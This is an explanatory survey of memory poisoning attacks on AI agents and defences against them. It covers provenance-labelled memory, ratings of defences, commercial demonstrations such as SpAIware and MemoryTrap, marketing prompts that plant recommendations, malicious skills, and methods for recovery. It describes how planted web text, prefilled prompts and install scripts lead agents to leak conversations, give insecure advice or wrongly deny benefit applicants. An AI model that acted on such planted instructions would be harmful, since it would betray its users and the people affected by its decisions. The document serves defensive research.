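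The agent may mention an untrusted value in an answer, but can use it in a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action. The assistant could pay Harlow Print's new account if the company's supplier register and the bank both confirmed it. Twenty emails repeating the account number would not confirm it. A user's authorisation covers one payment, to one payee, for one amount, so an attacker cannot reuse it or change the payee afterwards.

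In Louck's main benchmark, which used eight models, laundering attacks on an agent without a defence succeeded 68% of the time. With TMA-NM, none of the 192 attempts through each laundering route succeeded, and every properly confirmed legitimate action went ahead. The labels also survived in Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Attacks in Mem0 succeeded in half the runs without a defence and in none of the 96 runs with TMA-NM.

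When Louck removed the confirmation rule, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The user has to approve an action when two independent sources aren't available, and Louck does not establish how often that would happen in practice. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval cause fatigue, and a clerk who approves dozens of changes a day may approve a false one.

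Louck also reports failure rates for rival designs, but they come from simplified stand-ins. The stand-in for MemLineage let through 47% of laundering attacks. It assumes that laundering breaks the link between a note and its source, although MemLineage's simplest setting automatically links a new note to whatever the agent has just retrieved. The stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES let through 68%, and it assumes that everything in memory is clean. These figures show what would happen if those assumptions held and do not measure the original systems.

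### From the checked model to running code

Louck described the memory system in TLA+, a formal language for modelling how a system moves from one state to another. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two confirmations. A program called TLC examined all 3,270 states the model could reach and found none in which an untrusted item triggered a consequential action without the required confirmation or authorisation.

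TLC also found a three-step violation under rules that based authority on a note's content or on a link that laundering could break. In it, an untrusted item is stored, paraphrased and then acted on. TLC found another violation when Louck switched off the labelling of origins.

To go beyond three slots, Louck used an inductive argument. TLC started from every state that satisfied the safety conditions, including states the system would never reach, and confirmed that the conditions still held after one more step. Louck then argued by hand that the same reasoning applies to any number of slots and sessions. No program has checked this argument, and Louck does not claim a fully mechanised proof.

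The model assumes away much of what makes the problem hard in practice. Its rule for when the agent may act is identical to the safety property, so the agent cannot violate the property by acting. In the model, paraphrasing a note changes its wording but never its origin. A working harness has to recognise that a note came from an email, even if the agent read the email forty steps earlier and combined it with other material.

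Louck acknowledges that if a model pieces together an account number from several fragments in its context, the software may not detect where the number came from. In one of the supporting studies, the software traced values by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the values. Louck proposes attaching unforgeable labels to individual values, as CaMeL and FIDES do, but leaves this to future work.

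Louck also tested the actual code on 120 configurations of the rule for actions and 64 combinations of confirming sources. These tests would catch many programming errors but do not prove that the code always matches the model. Both the code and the model also depend on the trusted sources being honest. In Louck's simulations, an attacker who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time, while controlling one source was not enough. Two sources that share an upstream supplier can fail together, so the software needs information about such connections to count the pair as one source.

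### Which properties the defences secure

Qu and colleagues assessed 11 defences against their four integrity properties. They call a property fully enforced if the design provably secures it, and partly enforced if the design includes a relevant mechanism that an attacker might bypass. Their ratings come from analysing the designs, not from attacking them. The table covers seven of the defences, three of which protect OpenClaw or its surroundings:

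| Defence | Main mechanism | Instruction | Data flow | Judgement | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A model removes injected commands | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | A model checks that each action serves the task | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Rules limit which tool calls are allowed | Partial | Guaranteed where a policy covers it | None | None |
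| CaMeL | A plan from the request alone, with data tracking | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | A sandbox around OpenClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Checks on actions and safer versions of skills | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Sandboxes, permissions and content filters | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

CaMeL is the only one of these with a full rating for instruction integrity. An email cannot determine which tools it calls, which strongly supports that rating. But instruction integrity also covers instructions that users delegate. If CaMeL can't carry out delegated instructions that arrive after it has made its plan, it blocks some authorised actions as well as unauthorised ones. Relaxing the separation between instructions and data would restore some of those tasks but, as Qu and colleagues say, bring back the risk of confusing the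 two.

The full rating for data flow needs two qualifications. Qu and colleagues require labels on sensitive data to persist across sessions, but Louck describes CaMeL and FIDES as protecting the path from request to action within a single session. If that is right, CaMeL meets the definition only until the agent saves something and starts a new session. The protection also depends on the policy, as the inflated invoice example shows. Qu and colleagues acknowledge someone must write a policy for each new tool, which becomes impractical when an agent can choose from thousands of skills contributed by strangers.

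Their two ratings of "none" are easier to accept. CaMeL assumes that tools do what they claim, so a payment tool that secretly sent a copy of every invoice elsewhere would pass its checks. CaMeL also cannot stop a slanted document from distorting the quarantined model's assessment.

### Judgements that depend on untrusted text

CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the planner's decisions, but an agent choosing between two printers has to use the reviews, which are untrusted text. Restricting the form of its answer, even to a single bit, doesn't help, because the choice of printer is what a firm with slanted reviews wants to control.

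Software can protect part of such a judgement if someone breaks it into pieces. The user might decide in advance that price counts for half and delivery record for the other half. A quarantined model could extract the quoted prices, the company's own records could supply the delivery dates, and ordinary code could calculate the weighted total. Enthusiastic prose could then not change how much each factor counts. A firm could still quote a false price. The method also would not work for a task like reviewing a research paper, where nobody can list all the relevant facts beforehand.

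Another option is to limit how much any single source can contribute. Suppose seven reviews each get a score from a separate run of the model, and the assistant uses the median. If an attacker wrote at most three of them, the median must lie between the lowest and highest honest scores. This guarantee is loose, since adding three fake scores of 10 to honest scores of 6, 6, 7 and 8 raises the median from 6.5 to 8. It also requires a majority of honest reviews, which a firm can easily prevent by posting twenty of its own.

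No arrangement of labels and permissions can fully meet Qu and colleagues' condition for judgement integrity, because some component has to read the evidence and ignore only what is irrelevant. For open-ended questions that component is a language model, and Qu and colleagues regard stronger guarantees for this kind of reasoning as an open problem. Louck's design also leaves answers open to bias and protects only the actions that follow. An owner can still separate answers from actions, for instance by letting the assistant recommend a printer but requiring a person to compare the quotes and sign the contract.

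## Evidence from agents in use

The experiments and proofs so far show what attackers could do to an agent and what software could stop, but not how often people attack agents or what happens to users when they do. Evidence on these questions comes in three grades. The first is a demonstration, in which a researcher attacks a commercial product under controlled conditions. The second is hostile content found outside the laboratory, which shows that someone has attempted an attack. The third is confirmed harm, in which a real user lost money or data, or made a worse decision, because of an attack.

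### Demonstrations on commercial products

In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger gave an early demonstration, which he called SpAIware. Text on an untrusted web page led ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory. In the macOS app, those instructions made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations, including new chats, to a server Rehberger controlled for as long as the memory remained. OpenAI updated the app to block this way of sending data out, but untrusted content could still get ChatGPT to save a memory.

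In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a similar attack on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. A web page influenced the summary the agent saved at the end of a session, and in a later session the agent leaked details of the user's conversation. Unit 42 regarded this as a general weakness of language models rather than a single bug that Amazon could fix.

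In 2026, Cisco demonstrated a more invasive attack, called MemoryTrap, on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The user asks the agent to set up a code repository, and the agent offers to install the packages the project needs. If the user agrees, one of the packages runs a script as it installs, which is a normal feature of such packages and a well-known way to spread malware. The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. It also changes the settings so that extra text enters the context before each request and memory switches back on if the user has turned it off.

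Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to start every answer with a particular phrase, and the agent did so each time. Cisco then planted false security advice and asked the agent where to keep the secret key for an online service. The agent recommended putting it directly in the shared source code, advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning. The changes affected every project and session, and survived a restart of the machine.

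Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gave the memories less authority but did not stop a script from writing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user of a machine as fully trusted, along with any script the user runs, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is reasonable because an attacker who can run a script on someone's computer can already steal files. But writing to the agent's memory gives that attacker a lasting influence that is harder to notice, since the bad advice looks like the project's own rules and the user carries it out. In the OWASP article on memory, a Cisco employee accepts that Anthropic made the right fix for this attack and asks how many other tools still trust their stored context by default.

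Accounts of these demonstrations sometimes go beyond what the researchers tested. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* presents MemoryTrap as showing that one poisoned memory can spread between users. Cisco's own account describes the attack persisting on one user's machine and mentions insecure practices spreading to colleagues only as a possible consequence. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an assistant that reads hidden text about a travel company and recommends it a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. The security company Forcepoint made up this scenario to explain the threat.

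### Attempts in the wild

The best evidence that people outside laboratories try to plant memories in AI assistants comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Typically, a website offers a button for an AI summary of the page. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive examples added whole passages of advertising copy.

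This method avoids several of the defences described earlier, because the text arrives as the user's own message. A model that ranks instructions by source would give it the user's authority. In AM-Sentry's middle-level formula, an item from the user has an origin score of 1, so its vulnerability score is zero whatever it contains. A harness that checks the login would also accept it. The user clicked the button, but somebody else wrote the request, and the user may never have read it. To catch such requests, the harness would have to distinguish text that the user typed from text that a link supplied.

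Microsoft's findings are strong evidence that these attempts happen, but much weaker evidence that they work. The researchers showed an assistant saving such a memory, but they used a fictional website. They did not report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed. Their story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of poisoned advice is hypothetical. They noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Microsoft has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, including filters for known injections and controls that let users view and delete memories.

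In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, a public registry of skills that users can add to the personal agent OpenClaw. They disguised the skills as trading, cryptocurrency and productivity tools. Qu and colleagues put the number at over 1,000 in one passage and "hundreds" in another. Once installed, the skills could steal passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

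This hostile content appeared outside a test setting, but it is poor evidence about memory poisoning, because a skill can copy a wallet's keys without changing what the agent believes or wants. In Qu and colleagues' terms, such a skill violates tool integrity. They describe what the skills could do, but don't report how many victims there were or how the registry responded. Removing a skill from the registry would prevent new installations, but it would not delete existing copies or make stolen passwords safe again.

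Qu and colleagues also cite an audit of 42,447 skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them, or about 11,000. Unlike Microsoft's figure, this one has a clear denominator, but it measures something else. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker might use, and most programmers who leave one in their code mean no harm.

Neither report identifies a user whose agent acted on a poisoned memory and caused a loss. The complete attacks were demonstrations with no real victims, and the results of the real attempts in Microsoft's report are unknown.

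### What agent frameworks check by default

Whether such attempts succeed depends partly on the software that companies use to build their agents. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, audited three widely used frameworks: LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Two raters used documentation, source code and published security studies to look for six safeguards. "Optional" in this table means that a developer has to set the safeguard up, and often that it is incomplete even then:

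| Safeguard | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check between planning and acting | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limits on each session's tools | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Check on what enters memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checks wherever data moves between stages | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Verified messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
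| Monitoring while the agent runs | Optional | Optional | Optional |

None of the frameworks had any of the six safeguards switched on by default. All of them lacked a memory check, but OpenAI's framework has no built-in memory to protect. A developer who adds a memory store to it also has to add the check. The audit records only whether a safeguard exists, not how well it works. It also covers frameworks rather than finished products, and a careful company may have added its own checks.

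Hossain and colleagues then tested what could happen without a memory check. They used LangChain to build a simulated benefits agent, which had to approve applicants with incomes below $40,000 and more than two people in the household. At the eleventh of 40 claims, they added to its memory a false policy note with an instruction to refuse applicants from one region with incomes below $30,000. From then on, the agent refused every eligible applicant the note covered.

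This attack would be easy to miss in ordinary statistics. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, overall accuracy fell from 100% to 87.5%, or five wrong decisions in 40. Under a more complicated eligibility policy, wrongful refusals in the targeted group rose 3.5-fold while overall accuracy held steady. An office would have to compare error rates between groups of applicants to notice it.

A short program that checked each new memory prevented all the targeted refusals and added almost no delay. But its rules were closely matched to the attack. They rejected outside text that was meant to override policy or was in the wrong format, and any entry that singled out a demographic group. A false account number for Harlow Print, written in the expected format, would pass all of these checks.

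### When a poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

If the invoice assistant starts paying Harlow Print's money into the wrong account, the accounts department might reasonably blame the model and replace it. But the new model would read the same false note and make the same mistake.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied this problem in a laboratory with three agents that shared a document store and worked together on reports. An outsider uploaded a document that looked like an ordinary compliance policy but led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules kept out of such reports. The researchers tried 70 such documents, covering finance and health records.

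Four safety classifiers screened each document when it entered the store, when an agent retrieved it and when the agents produced a report. According to the paper's abstract, the classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints, but the detailed results show that two of them flagged some cases. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% at the report stage. WildGuard flagged 30% at that stage and 14% when the document entered the store. Granite Guardian detected nothing, and neither did AprielGuard, whose training covered memory poisoning. Of the 70 documents, 54 caused violations and no classifier flagged them at any stage.

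Ahad and colleagues then took 64 failures that they knew a planted document had caused, and applied three existing methods for tracing an agent's failure to its source:

- One method blamed the model in all 64 cases.
- Another blamed memory in 32 cases and the model in 32.
- The remaining method gave an ambiguous result every time.

The abstract reports only that the attribution system found the model at fault in every case, but this is true of just one of the three methods. An investigator who used all three would get conflicting answers and so have a reason to keep looking.

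The paper also argues that auditing the model can never settle the question, because a badly trained model with a clean memory could produce identical logs. This is right if the investigator has only those logs. But when gpt-oss-20b was the agent, it cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning in 59 of 65 successful cases. A company that kept the agent's reasoning and a list of what it retrieved would usually have a good lead.

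The investigator can also remove a suspect document and run the task again. Ahad and colleagues automated this. Their software repeats the task to confirm the fault, then removes stored items one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, until the fault disappears. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones, although with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be around 20%.

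In the three scenarios where this failed, the model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs, which the system had saved back into the store. Removing items one at a time will also fail when two items carry the same poison, since each removal leaves the other in place. This can happen when poison spreads to later entries, which Yang and colleagues call propagation. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because 20 suspect items have more than a million combinations.

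### Why the number of cases is hard to estimate

A case of memory poisoning becomes public only if someone notices the bad behaviour, traces it to memory and publishes the result:

reported cases = actual cases × P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(published | traced)

We can infer little about the number of cases from the number of public reports unless we can estimate how often people notice cases, trace them correctly and publish them. Suppose people notice 10% of cases, correctly trace half of those and publish a fifth of the ones they trace. Then 1,000 cases lead to ten public reports. Twenty cases would also lead to ten reports if people noticed and correctly traced all of them and published half.

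Delay makes memory poisoning harder to notice and trace. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia as saying that an agent may act on a planted fact weeks later. By then, the user has little reason to suspect a button on a website. Microsoft recommends that users review their assistant's stored memories, but TechRadar notes that many never do.

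Microsoft may also have missed attempts that simply stated a false fact. Every prompt it found contained words such as "remember", and the searches it recommends to security teams look for those words. If its own researchers searched in a similar way, they would not have found attempts without them. The count of 50 also covers only links in email, and Microsoft does not say how many links it examined, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

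Other writers have since misreported these figures. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, puts the number of companies at over 50 instead of 31. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated. Ahad and colleagues cite the 31 companies as organisations that keep retraining their models while the poison stays in memory, but these were the companies behind the links.

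Microsoft's report is compatible with the view that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely, if "attackers" means criminals. Microsoft says all the cases involved real businesses, which used freely available tools advertised as improving a company's visibility in AI answers and may have considered this ordinary marketing. The report shows that the technique has spread beyond security researchers. It provides much less evidence about targeted fraud, because a marketer has to show the same link to many people, while a thief who wants to redirect Harlow Print's payments needs to send only one email.

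### Recovering from a poisoned memory

Restarting an agent leaves a poisoned memory in place. Suppose Harlow Print complains on 28 April that it has not received its money, and the company traces the false account number to an email of 3 March. A full recovery would then have several steps:

1. Stop the assistant from making payments, and keep a copy of its memory and logs.
2. Use the provenance records to find everything derived from the email, including summaries, records of payments to the false account and copies held by other agents.
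3. Remove or restore the affected entries, and rebuild any that the assistant still needs from sources that the email did not influence.
4. Close the route by which the false note got in.
5. Test the assistant on a new invoice from Harlow Print and on its ordinary work.

Restoring the whole memory to its state on 2 March would be simpler, but the assistant would lose eight weeks of legitimate updates. If those included an authorised change to another supplier's account, the assistant would go back to paying the old account.

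Attackers can also make lasting changes outside an agent's memory. After MemoryTrap, for example, clearing the memory files would not have been enough, because the script had also changed the settings that fed text into the agent's context. The infected package would also have to be removed, or a later installation could poison the files again.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a recovery trial with 30 planted entries. It scores each recovery method as follows:

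recovery score = harmonic mean of (poison removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

Doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison, and wiping the memory scores zero because it keeps nothing useful. A method that removed 90% of the poison, kept 60% of the useful memory and stopped any poison from returning would score 0.72.

Provenance records helped most in the trial. Detectors that examined only the content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, because they looked for injected commands and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible false statements. No automatic method could remove instructions embedded in true memories from trusted sources without also destroying the true part. A note that combined Harlow Print's real new address with instructions to pay a false account would pose this problem. *memorywire* sets such entries aside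 for a person to review.

In a larger study, *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can clean their own memories. They ran 310 test cases on each of 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. After poisoning the memory, they asked the agent to repair it without saying what to remove or keep. Agents removed or neutralised the malicious content without losing any required memory in 56.1% of poisoned cases.

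Even these results come from a fairly easy version of the problem, because the repair began straight after the poison entered memory, before the agent had used it in later sessions and created further entries from it. Results also depended on the memory system, differing by up to 41 percentage points from those with the harness's own memory. A language model judged most outcomes, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

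Deleting every poisoned entry may still leave the agent without the correct information. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that had to recall the label on a button in an office system. Its memory held three poisoned entries: a false observation, a false statement based on it, and a false short answer based on that statement. Some repair methods deleted all three, but the agent then named a different wrong button. Wiping the whole memory also produced a wrong answer. With another method, the agent regenerated the original false label after the deletion.

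The paper's own method traced which entries depended on the false observation, deleted them and replayed the relevant steps with the correct evidence. It rebuilt all three entries and kept the rest of the memory intact. This single worked case illustrates the method but is limited evidence of how often it succeeds. The replay also has to exclude the source of the poison, because if the assistant reread its March emails, it would save the false account number again.

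In all of these tests, the researchers had planted the poison themselves and could check exactly what remained. A company cleaning up after a real attack cannot be sure it has found every entry, so the final test matters more and is harder to design. One correct payment to Harlow Print would show that the assistant now retrieves the right account for that request, but it would not rule out a second false note that comes up only when someone asks about refunds. In an interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler recommends expiry dates for memories, which would limit how long such a note could last but also require the company to reconfirm its correct records periodically.
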